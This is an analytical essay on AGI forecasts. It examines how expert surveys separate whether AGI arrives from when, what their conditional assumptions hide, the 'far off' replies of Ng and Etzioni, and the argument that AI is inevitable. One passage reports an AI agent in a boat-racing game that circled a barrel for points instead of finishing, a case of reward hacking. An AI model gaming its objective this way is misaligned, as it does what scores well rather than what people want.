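Most people aren't sure of the rate. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of "never", 40% on the fast rate and 40% on the slow one. After thirty years without arrival, "never" has risen to 34% and the slow rate to 51%, while the fast rate has dropped to 15%. A long absence is therefore evidence mainly against the fast rate, and the probability it loses is split between the slow rate and "never". Critics who treat a string of missed dates as proof that a technology will never come assign all of that probability to "never".

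Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe Selukar and Othus's rule for cure models, which checks whether a study has run long enough. It divides the share of uncured patients who should still be free of the event at the end of the study by the share of all patients who are. If the result is below 5%, the study has probably run long enough. If we apply the rule to a technology with a 20% chance of never arriving and an arrival rate of 5% a year otherwise, the ratio is 59% after thirty years and takes about ninety years to fall below 5%.

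Years without a technology are evidence that it will never arrive only if somebody could have succeeded in those years. Nobody built a telephone in the fifteenth century, but this was no evidence that nobody ever would, since the hazard rate was practically zero until people understood electricity. And if someone starts out certain that the technology will arrive, so that $p$ is one, the formula gives zero for "never" after any number of years.

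### Splitting a real forecast

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to forecast separately whether AGI would arrive and when. It defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system existed. They also gave the year in which they expected this, if it happened.

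According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050. Superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also said 80%, and 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives this:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
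| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| The end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. The institute's own heading for these results gives 2050 as the median forecast and leaves out the "if", so a reader could easily conclude that the experts put the chance by 2050 at 50%. The missing 20% covers both AGI arriving in 2100 or later and AGI never arriving.

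Even the 40% is only a rough guide, because multiplying two medians needn't give the median of anything. Take three experts:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Second expert | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Third expert | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 10%. This can happen when the people who are surest that AGI is coming also expect it latest. If the surest people expect it earliest, which seems more natural, multiplying the medians works. The published medians alone don't show which is true of this panel.

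They also hide how much people disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a sharper split in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. One large group put the chance that machines could do every human occupation by 2100 close to zero, and another put it close to one. When he repeated the original analysis, which averages everybody's probabilities, the average reached 50% in about 2110 but didn't reach 80% until 2843. Few respondents can have had a date that late in mind, so the long wait more likely comes from a minority who give full automation little chance by any date. What looks like a very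 late $F$ is therefore partly a disagreement about $p$.

### What the questions take for granted

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of AI researchers and theorists about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They asked everyone to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents gave the years by which they would put the chance of such machines existing at 10%, 50% and 90%, or ticked a box marked "never".

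A tick in that box for the 90% date means that the person's probability never reaches 90%, not that the machines will never exist. The ticks therefore give information about each person's eventual probability that the dates can't. 1.2% of people ticked "never" for the 10% date, 4.1% for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. If they understood the box in this way, about five in six thought the machines at least 90% likely to arrive some day, provided that science carried on. Müller and Bostrom left the ticks out when they calculated the median dates. Counting "never" as later than any year would have either left the median 90% date at 2075 or made it later.

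They also obtained the results of a live poll at a conference in 2006, where 41% of 123 people said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. That outcome is more demanding and the respondents were a different group, so the two polls don't show that opinion changed. In a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, only four people (3.9%) said AGI can't be achieved, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Someone who thinks AGI is possible but that governments will ban it permanently would not choose that answer, even though she also expects it never to arrive.

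AI Impacts, a research group, ran the 2023 survey that Adamczewski analysed. The survey asked 1,714 researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, with the same assumption about undisrupted science. Their combined forecast reaches 50% by 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Another 774 researchers answered a similar question about every occupation, without that assumption, and their combined forecast reaches 50% by 2116.

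Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap between these dates, though they mention wars, bans and other disruptions as one possible cause. The people who answered about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. In the next round, from December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the reason for the gap was still unclear.

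Both questions were also about what machines could do, not what people would do with them. The instructions for the tasks question include "Think feasibility, not adoption". For a separate list of 39 narrower tasks, the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, and added, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." Because the questions exclude that choice, the answers don't show whether people could decide against a technology.

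Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each set. Every such curve eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent an eventual probability of 80%. Grace and colleagues recorded answers of "never" as 100,000,000 years, and they say that the exact number made no difference to their results. The fitted curves therefore can't show how many researchers doubted that the machines would ever be possible.

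In any case, few of them wrote "never". Adamczewski's table of the answers gives an average of about 457,000 years for the 90% date in the tasks question. If this average includes the recorded "nevers", as its size suggests, at most one person in two hundred can have written "never", because more would have pushed the average higher. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% answered "never" for an easier milestone. The two surveys were a decade apart and chose their experts differently, but offering people a "never" box to tick may also matter. Asking for a date may matter too, since "In how many years will this be 90% likely?" suggests that it will be. Half the researchers in the 2023 survey instead gave the chance of arrival within a fixed number of years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years, compared with 17 for those who gave dates.

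Other forecasts come with other conditions. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed predictions about AI, has made forecasts that assume progress goes about as fast as is feasible. A short summary can easily omit such an assumption. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references the group's November 2026 update, whose subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", does not include any condition. An intelligence explosion is a rapid improvement of AI by AI. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, people typically forecast an arrival date by spreading their probability over a range of years. If they can also assign some probability to dates after the last year shown, that portion covers both "very late" and "never".

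### Why these forecasts can't show that AI is unstoppable

A forecast that assumes science continues undisrupted can't be evidence that nobody could disrupt it. Similarly, a pan of water on a lit stove is almost certain to boil if everyone leaves it alone, but we can't infer from this whether the cook can turn off the gas.

To get from such a forecast to an ordinary one, somebody has to add the chance that the assumption is false:

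$$P(A) = P(C)\,P(A \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(A \mid \text{not } C)$$

$A$ is arrival by some date and $C$ is the condition. The 2023 survey gives 50% for $P(A \mid C)$ by 2047. If there is a 20% chance of a disruption that would rule out arrival by then, the overall chance is 40%. People who argue over whether AI can be stopped disagree about how likely such a disruption is and what effect it would have, and neither estimate comes from the survey.

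It also isn't clear what the condition excludes. A world war would surely count as a "major negative disruption" of human scientific activity. A treaty banning only the largest AI projects might not, since it would leave the rest of science alone and researchers who welcomed it might not call it negative. Respondents may therefore have differed on whether to allow for a ban. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 survey asked people to assume only that no global catastrophe halted progress, so their answers could include the possibility of a peaceful ban.

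The Forecasting Research Institute's published question has no such condition, so its 80% can reflect treaties and wars as well as technical failure. That makes it a better guide to what will happen, but it doesn't show that people couldn't prevent AGI. A panelist who thinks a treaty would work, but that nobody will sign one, can still answer 80% or more. A survey could find out whether researchers think a ban would prevent AGI by asking them the question twice, first assuming that the American and Chinese governments both ban the work and enforce the ban, then assuming that they don't. If the researchers gave nearly the same probability of AGI ever arriving both times, that would mean they think such a ban could do little except change the date.

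## When AI is called inevitable but far off

Someone who thinks superhuman AI is bound to come can still put off dealing with it for years if she also thinks it is far off. In the 2010s, several prominent AI researchers answered warnings about AI by saying that superhuman AI was a long way off. What they said was more varied than the versions people usually repeat, and some of their arguments would have been reasons to wait even if superhuman AI had been close.

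### Surer of the outcome than of the route

Vernor Vinge published his first article on the singularity in *Omni*, a science magazine, in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his prediction that people would "soon create intelligences greater than our own". He was more confident of that result than of the technology that would produce it.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave one reason for this confidence: superhuman intelligence could arrive in several ways. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks of computers and their users might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to their computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

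If each of these four routes independently has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 87%. But Vinge says the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. Suppose the hardware has a 50% chance of becoming good enough, and each of those three routes has an 80% chance of working if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Each route still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the four works falls to 70%.

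It can be reasonable to be more confident in an outcome than in any one route to it, though less so when the routes share a weak point. The date is harder to predict without knowing the route, because some routes take longer. Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. One of them, the mathematician I. J. Good, had written in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

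Vinge also considered that the singularity might never happen. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people believed, and that the computers of the day might therefore be ten billion times too weak. Vinge thought that if the minority were right, hardware might stop improving before the singularity could happen. Still, he held that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He later sounded less certain. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future that avoided catastrophe. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

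Vinge expected the singularity within about thirty years, so he never argued that it was far enough off to wait. Andrew Ng also thought nobody knew how to get there, and concluded that there was nothing useful to do yet.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, Mars might be crowded and polluted, with people dying there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

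Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software of the time to software that turns evil. He thought some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and added, "I don't know". That is a statement about the date, though it is easy to hear it as "it will never happen". He also said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, which is a statement about what anyone could usefully do.

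Andrew Ng repeated his comparison of AI fears to worries about overpopulation on Mars for years, with different emphases. He told Fortune (2016) that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, and that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that there was no clear path to sentient AI. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, an answer on Quora, he complained that fear of killer AI was leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom" when they should worry about lost jobs. The word "phantom" implies that the problem doesn't exist, whereas overpopulation on Mars could become a real problem one day.

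Ng's reasons for thinking AI is distant don't fit together well. In the interview he said human-level AI would need significantly different ideas from the ones researchers had. On Quora he said nobody could predict when the next breakthrough would come. If both are true, the date is very uncertain and could be near.

Ng's claim that it was too early to work on the problem doesn't depend on when AI arrives. Researchers can't make a vaccine for a virus that nobody has identified, even if the epidemic will start next month. But they can build laboratories and stockpile masks, and Ng's critics thought AI researchers could do something similar.

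In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered that AI research was more like planning to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat or drink there. The comparison works only if AI researchers are working toward human-level AI. Ng could reply that he was working on speech recognition and had no plans to build human-level AI.

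There is some evidence that useful early work was possible. In December 2016, nine months after Ng's remarks in *Fortune*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI published a recording of an AI system playing a boat-racing game. The system had learned that it could score by driving through a certain barrel, so it kept circling there, crashing into walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) argued that language models pose the same problem, because they too may pursue a score that doesn't quite match what people want. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, and OpenAI used a version of this method for ChatGPT five years later. So people could do useful work on part of the problem in the 2010s, but they didn't solve it, and Clark still calls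 these "hard problems".

### Etzioni's survey and Russell's answer

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, first replied that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). If he was right that a machine can be very intelligent without having aims of its own, that would be reassuring even if the machine arrived tomorrow.

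In 2016 Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies. Nobody chose the next ten years, six chose ten to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose "never". Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

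One of the 54 was Russell, who did see it as a threat. That November, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered them gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also note that Bostrom's argument for preparing early doesn't assume that superintelligence is near, and that by Etzioni's reasoning people should ignore climate change too.

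Etzioni's longest option also grouped people who expected superintelligence in 2045 with people who expected it in the year 3000, although only the second group could agree with Ng about Mars. In his response, Etzioni wrote that "time will tell" and stood by the value of his data.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies the replies to warnings about AI and compares them with scepticism about other sciences. The comparison may suit people who deny a danger despite good evidence for it. It seems less apt for someone who accepts the danger but thinks work on it should start later, because any mistake she is making is in her planning.

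### What a plan to wait needs

A city council that expects to need a tram line in thirty years can sensibly put off ordering the trams if three conditions hold:

1. Building the line takes less time than the council has left.
2. The council can undo whatever it does in the meantime. If it sells the land along the route and people build houses there, it may have to buy them all back.
3. If the city needs the trams sooner than expected, the council will find out early enough to build them.

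The same conditions apply to AI. Suppose a government gives a certain kind of AI a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance of arriving within 25. The government needs ten years to prepare, because it has to train inspectors, pass laws and reach agreements with other countries. For simplicity, let the probability rise by two percentage points a year between year five and year 25.

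| The government starts | It is ready in | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 10 | 20% |
| In five years | Year 15 | 30% |
| In fifteen years | Year 25 | 50% |

The 25-year forecast is a median, so if an official subtracts the ten years of preparation and the government starts in fifteen, there is an even chance that AI will arrive before the government is ready. Even if the government starts today, there is a 20% chance that it will be too late.

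Whether the government should start today depends on the cost. Starting now instead of in five years cuts the chance of being unprepared by ten percentage points, which is worth doing if being unprepared would cost more than ten times as much as doing the work early. If Ng is right that early work is useless, the first five years of effort achieve nothing, and the government is ready in year 15 whether it starts now or in five years. The usefulness of early work can therefore matter as much as when AI arrives.

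The government might prefer to wait for a warning, which would be safe whatever the median date was if warnings always came at least ten years ahead. If the warning came only three years ahead, the government would be seven years short, even if AI was two centuries away. This government can't be counting on ten years' warning, because it hasn't had a warning yet and still gives a 20% chance that AI will arrive within ten years.

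Dafoe and Russell tell a story about how quickly expert opinion can go out of date. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first atomic bombs exploded twelve years later, so Szilard had enough warning for a ten-year plan, but anyone who relied on Rutherford had less. This is one case, picked because the expert was wrong, and experts have also been right to dismiss many things.

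The comparison with climate change is weaker because it relies on the second condition without showing that AI meets it. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will stay in the air for centuries, so waiting does lasting harm. It is less clear what waiting makes permanent with AI. Nobody can take back a published method, and an industry that has spent twenty years building and hiring will probably be harder to restrain than a new one. Someone who thinks AI can wait needs to explain why these effects don't matter much, or why people could reverse them later.

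### Disagreements about how far ahead to look

People who agree about what computers can do now may still disagree about when AI will arrive. Fisher and Severini think this is partly because people disagree about which time frames are appropriate for predictions. Ray Kurzweil traces a trend from the Big Bang to the singularity. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years and was sceptical of any longer forecast. The philosopher Margaret Boden also distrusts long-range predictions. Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge can't settle which of the three is right, because the three have different views of what history can teach.

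Declining to forecast more than ten years ahead is different from predicting that nothing will happen after that. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate leaves open whether AGI will arrive in year eleven. Etzioni's phrase "beyond the foreseeable horizon" obscures this difference because it describes how far ahead the forecaster can see, not how far away the technology is.

In other cases the disagreement is over when a trend will end. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Kurzweil answered that they differ only about how long the levelling off will take. Evidence can sometimes settle such a question. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72%, though he called the figure notional. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92%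 and still rising. They therefore go too far when they describe the dispute over time frames as beyond scientific proof, because people can check a forecast later even if nobody can prove in advance which kind of curve is right.

### How the forecasts have moved

The 2023 and 2024 surveys of AI researchers belong to a series that AI Impacts started in 2016. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%.

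| Survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines able to do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers surveyed in 2016 thought machines had an even chance of mastering every task within 45 years. By the end of 2024, the estimate had fallen to about 18 years. Only eight years had passed, so the expected date had moved about 19 years earlier, and a planner who had relied on the first estimate would now expect to have that much less time. Different people answered each time, so some of the change may come from who took part.

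Some forecasts have moved later. The date for occupations moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier again. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives that year, but by November 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was saying "around 2030". Good's forecast failed when the twentieth century ended, and Vinge's range has four years left.

These shifts are a reason to distrust any plan that depends on a single date, whichever way the next survey goes.

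### People who still expect a long wait

Many informed people still expect AGI to take decades. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel predicted that AGI would arrive in 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming it comes this century at all.

There are respectable reasons to expect AGI to arrive late. Fisher and Severini cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so each advance takes more work than the last. Other economists argue that slow progress in one part of the economy holds back the parts that depend on it. Acemoglu doubts that AI can do much better than people at tasks such as management, where there is often no clear right answer to learn from. None of these arguments implies that AGI is impossible, and they may not even imply a long wait if companies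 increase their spending fast enough or AI takes over much of the research.

Kevin Kelly is sceptical for another reason. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also found no evidence that AI was improving exponentially, although the resources going into it were growing exponentially. When he asked Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil said that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing power and complexity, so AI advances one level at a time. Kurzweil thought few levels remained and kept his date of 2029. The two men could agree on how AI was progressing and still disagree about the date, because it depends on how many levels are left. Researchers have since found measures on which AI does improve exponentially, such as the length of the software tasks it can complete.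 These measures address Kelly's point about exponential improvement but not his objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity.

### The claim that AGI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that nobody will ever build AGI, so they don't belong with the people who expect a long wait. Faster progress might persuade someone who expects AGI in 2090 to predict an earlier date, but Landgrebe and Smith don't predict a date at all.

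Their argument relies on the idea of an *ergodic* process, one in which following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They show how these averages can differ with a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, the money grows by 5% a round. But a typical gambler who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together leave her with 90% of what she had.

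Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and the world in which people act are non-ergodic in a much more complicated way. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, and the usual theory guarantees good results only if new data comes from the same distribution, which it doesn't in an open, changing world. They conclude that nobody can obtain the mathematical models that general intelligence would require. They don't think the mind is non-physical, and they accept that a computer could run such a model if somebody had one.

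The argument's weak point is the step from "no guarantee" to "impossible". A method can work in new situations even if no theorem guarantees that it will. People also learn from the past and often cope with situations they have never met. Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains can do this and call it intelligence. But if a physical brain can do it without anyone having a complete model of the world, they need to explain why no machine could.

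Landgrebe and Smith also examine tests of AI systems. OpenAI checked 138 problems that one of its models had often failed on a well-known programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. On a harder test with less risk of leaked answers, leading models scored only about 23% when it came out, though later models have more than doubled that. They concede that a flawed test can't show that machines lack an ability, only that high scores on that test were poor evidence of it.

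### Did the argument about dates hide another question?

People who argue about when AI will arrive may never ask whether anyone could prevent it. If forecasters then come to expect AI sooner, the people who said it was far off lose the argument about timing, and they may also seem to have conceded that AI can't be stopped. This is a hypothesis about how the debate went, and the evidence for it is mixed.

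Etzioni asked experts when they expected superintelligence, and let them choose from three ranges of dates and "never". Someone who expected it in forty years unless governments banned it had to choose the same answer as someone who expected it in forty years and thought no ban could work. Dafoe and Russell added up the answers that gave dates and wrote that Etzioni could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They were making a point about how he had presented his results, but those experts had only said when they expected superintelligence. Kelly reports that at a conference soon afterwards, nine AI experts on a panel all agreed that superhuman AI was "inevitable and not far away".

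Clark makes a similar division in his speech. He says technology pessimists think AGI is impossible, while optimists think people can build it and it might arrive soon. This division has no obvious place for someone who thinks people could build AGI soon but could also decide not to. But Clark himself doesn't call AGI inevitable. He expects progress to continue "as long as we give it the resources it needs", and he thinks the public deserves a vote.

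Calling AI far off can help its promoters as well as its sceptics. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that grand promises about a vague, distant future are nearly impossible to check, so they can attract money for years and make AGI seem unavoidable. He bases this on documents and statements by people in the industry, which show how they talk but not what listeners come to believe.

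Psychologists have studied how distance in time affects people's thinking, though not to answer this question. In 1998 Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope reported that students choosing an assignment for several weeks ahead cared more about how interesting it was, and less about how difficult, than students choosing one for the near future. If people think about AI in the same way, then while it seems far off they will ask whether it would be good or bad, and once it seems close they will ask what anyone can do about it. That would explain why the question of prevention got little attention early on. But by the same reasoning, shorter forecasts should lead people to ask whether AI can be prevented, whereas under the hypothesis they would treat that question as settled.

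A 2012 study by Kristin Laurin and her colleagues fits the hypothesis better. People who read that a lower speed limit was definitely coming tended to find reasons to like it, while those who read that it might still not happen tended to resist it. So people who hear that AI is certain to arrive might stop objecting. But the study was about a modest law, and it measured whether people liked the law, not whether they thought anyone could stop it.

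Research on climate change gives reason not to rely too much on distance as an explanation. In a survey of British adults that Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon analysed in 2012, people who saw climate change as closer were generally more worried about it. But people who expected serious effects in distant, poorer countries were also readier to act. In a 2023 review, Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute found no consistent evidence that making climate change seem closer leads people to do more about it.

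Many AI researchers cared about safety even though they thought advanced AI was distant. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which gave the forecast of 45 years, found that nearly half of the researchers wanted more safety research and only 11% thought the field already gave it too much priority. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a round-up of researchers' views from the same period, includes the computer scientist David McAllester, who thought it inevitable that machines would one day design smarter versions of themselves.

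The timing of the public debate also counts against the hypothesis. Vinge asked "Can the Singularity be Avoided?" in the same 1993 essay in which he gave his dates, and he answered with an argument about competition. In March 2023, when many people had just started to think AI was much closer, thousands signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. If shorter forecasts made prevention seem a settled question, fewer people should have been raising it then, but far more were.

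## The argument that AI is coming anyway

People who ask AI companies to stop often hear that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) turn this reply into a general theory of technology in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they argue that the choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that only helps them is a false one, because somebody will build the replacements in any case.

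They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these "will only delay the inevitable". The stream is like the marble in the bowl, which settles at the bottom from almost any starting point. Much of their evidence that technology behaves this way concerns when technologies arrived, not whether anyone could have prevented them.

### Lenses, telescopes and chips

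Barnett and colleagues begin with the fact that technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or electric lighting before they learned to generate electricity. But this dependence only sets the earliest date at which a technology could arrive. Craftsmen ground lenses for spectacles for about three hundred years before anyone made a telescope.

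To set a latest date for an invention, the paper adds that invention "follows quickly" once the prerequisites exist. It cites the telephone, the jet engine and the process for extracting aluminium, each of which was invented by two people at nearly the same time. It also cites OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The paper infers from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

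This argument uses a claim about timing to support a claim about preventability. The two-year gap suggests that somebody was eager to use the chips. But nobody was trying to stop OpenAI, so the gap can't show that an attempt would have failed. Similarly, a house that sells on its first day on the market was clearly in demand, but the owner could still have refused to sell it.

Drago thinks even the timing depended on people's choices. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and most of its staff didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. His estimate of decades is a guess, but if he is right, the gap after 2020 could easily have been much longer. However, all his examples are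 choices that sped AI up, and a technology that people brought forward by decades might still have been bound to arrive decades later. He too is using evidence about timing to answer a claim about whether AI could be prevented.

Barnett and colleagues also cite societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Spanish and the Aztecs both had irrigation, street grids, currency, a concept of zero and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Spain had not invented zero independently but got it from India by way of the Arab world. Drago adds that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own and solved the same problems in other ways.

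### Bans that failed

The argument that people can't hold back a powerful technology draws on several governments' failed attempts. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing presses in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but Protestantism grew anyway. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let the government read encrypted messages. Both efforts collapsed within five years.

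In all of these cases the technology already existed, and a government was trying to control who used it or what they used it for. The paper's main example, nuclear weapons, also concerns efforts to limit the spread of something that worked. Such cases show how hard it is to stop others from copying an invention. They give much less evidence about how hard it is to prevent the invention in the first place, and nobody has yet made an AI system that can do every job.

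Barnett and colleagues could answer that today's AI systems are early versions of that machine, so it is too late to stop people from starting. That is fair, but encryption is still a poor comparison, because anyone with a home computer could run encryption software, whereas training the most advanced AI takes enormous sums of money and many specialised chips. A trained model is more like encryption, because people can copy it as easily as any other file.

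The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025) that people have shaped technology before and can do so again. He cites recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists in the 1970s first banned experiments with it and then regulated them. This shows that scientists can choose to stop, but they later resumed the work, so the ban delayed the technology and made it safer. Barnett and colleagues allow for delays and regulation of this kind.

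They admit that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but set it aside. They argue that cloning, even if perfected, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They also consider the time since it became feasible, about one human generation, too short to tell us much.

The second reason has some merit, but the same rule makes any count of bans misleading. A ban that collapses after five years immediately counts as a failure, but one that has held for thirty years doesn't yet count as a success. Judging marriages only by those that have ended would similarly suggest that no marriage lasts. The reason based on competitive advantage is better because it doesn't depend on how long we have waited.

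### The strongest version

That reason also suggests a narrower claim, which is the one worth debating. Barnett and colleagues say that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" and does something nothing else can do. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams also produce electricity, but no conventional bomb can replace a nuclear one.

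The argument is that if a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage that they can't get any other way, somebody will eventually develop it, whatever anyone does to prevent it. Its proponents think AI meets this description because a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refused AI would quickly fall far behind the rest.

This version of the argument has no deadline. It depends almost entirely on competition and doesn't need the history of simultaneous invention. Drago complains that the claim has been narrowed from technologies in general to only the decisive ones. Narrowing a claim is a good response to counterexamples, but the narrower claim doesn't support the broader one's conclusions, such as that the course of civilization "has already been fixed".

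The paper partly answers Drago's charge that nothing could refute the thesis, because it names full automation in advance as a decisive case. Naming several other such technologies would answer him better.

Drago could also use Barnett and colleagues' condition about substitutes to argue against them. He wants companies to build AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. He thinks such tools could improve faster because they would have more customers and companies could learn from them, much as solar panels became cheaper when manufacturers made more of them. If the tools worked about as well as full automation for nearly the same price, then by that condition governments could restrict full automation as they restricted nuclear power.

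The authors answer with an example about cleaning. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. So the disagreement is about how much output a country would lose by keeping people involved. Voters might well accept a 5% loss, but if the country's rivals produced a hundred times as much, keeping people involved would be much harder. Drago admits that he can't guarantee his approach will work.

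Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist workers in the short run and replace them only in the long run. That seems to conflict with their condition that the advantage must be quick. They can reply that they mean quick once the technology exists, as they do when they discuss cloning. But until then, a country might lose little by restricting full automation, because tools that assist workers would still be the better product.

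### Small events and large outcomes

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors, but he correctly judged it a false alarm and didn't. If he had followed his orders, the Soviet Union might have started a nuclear war, and the survivors would very likely not have been training language models by 2022.

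Petrov's decision shows that what people did could change the future. Barnett and colleagues could accept this and still keep their thesis by adding Bostrom's condition that technological development doesn't stop. Their thesis would be in more trouble if small events could lead to a flourishing civilization that never automated its work, but Petrov's decision doesn't show that.

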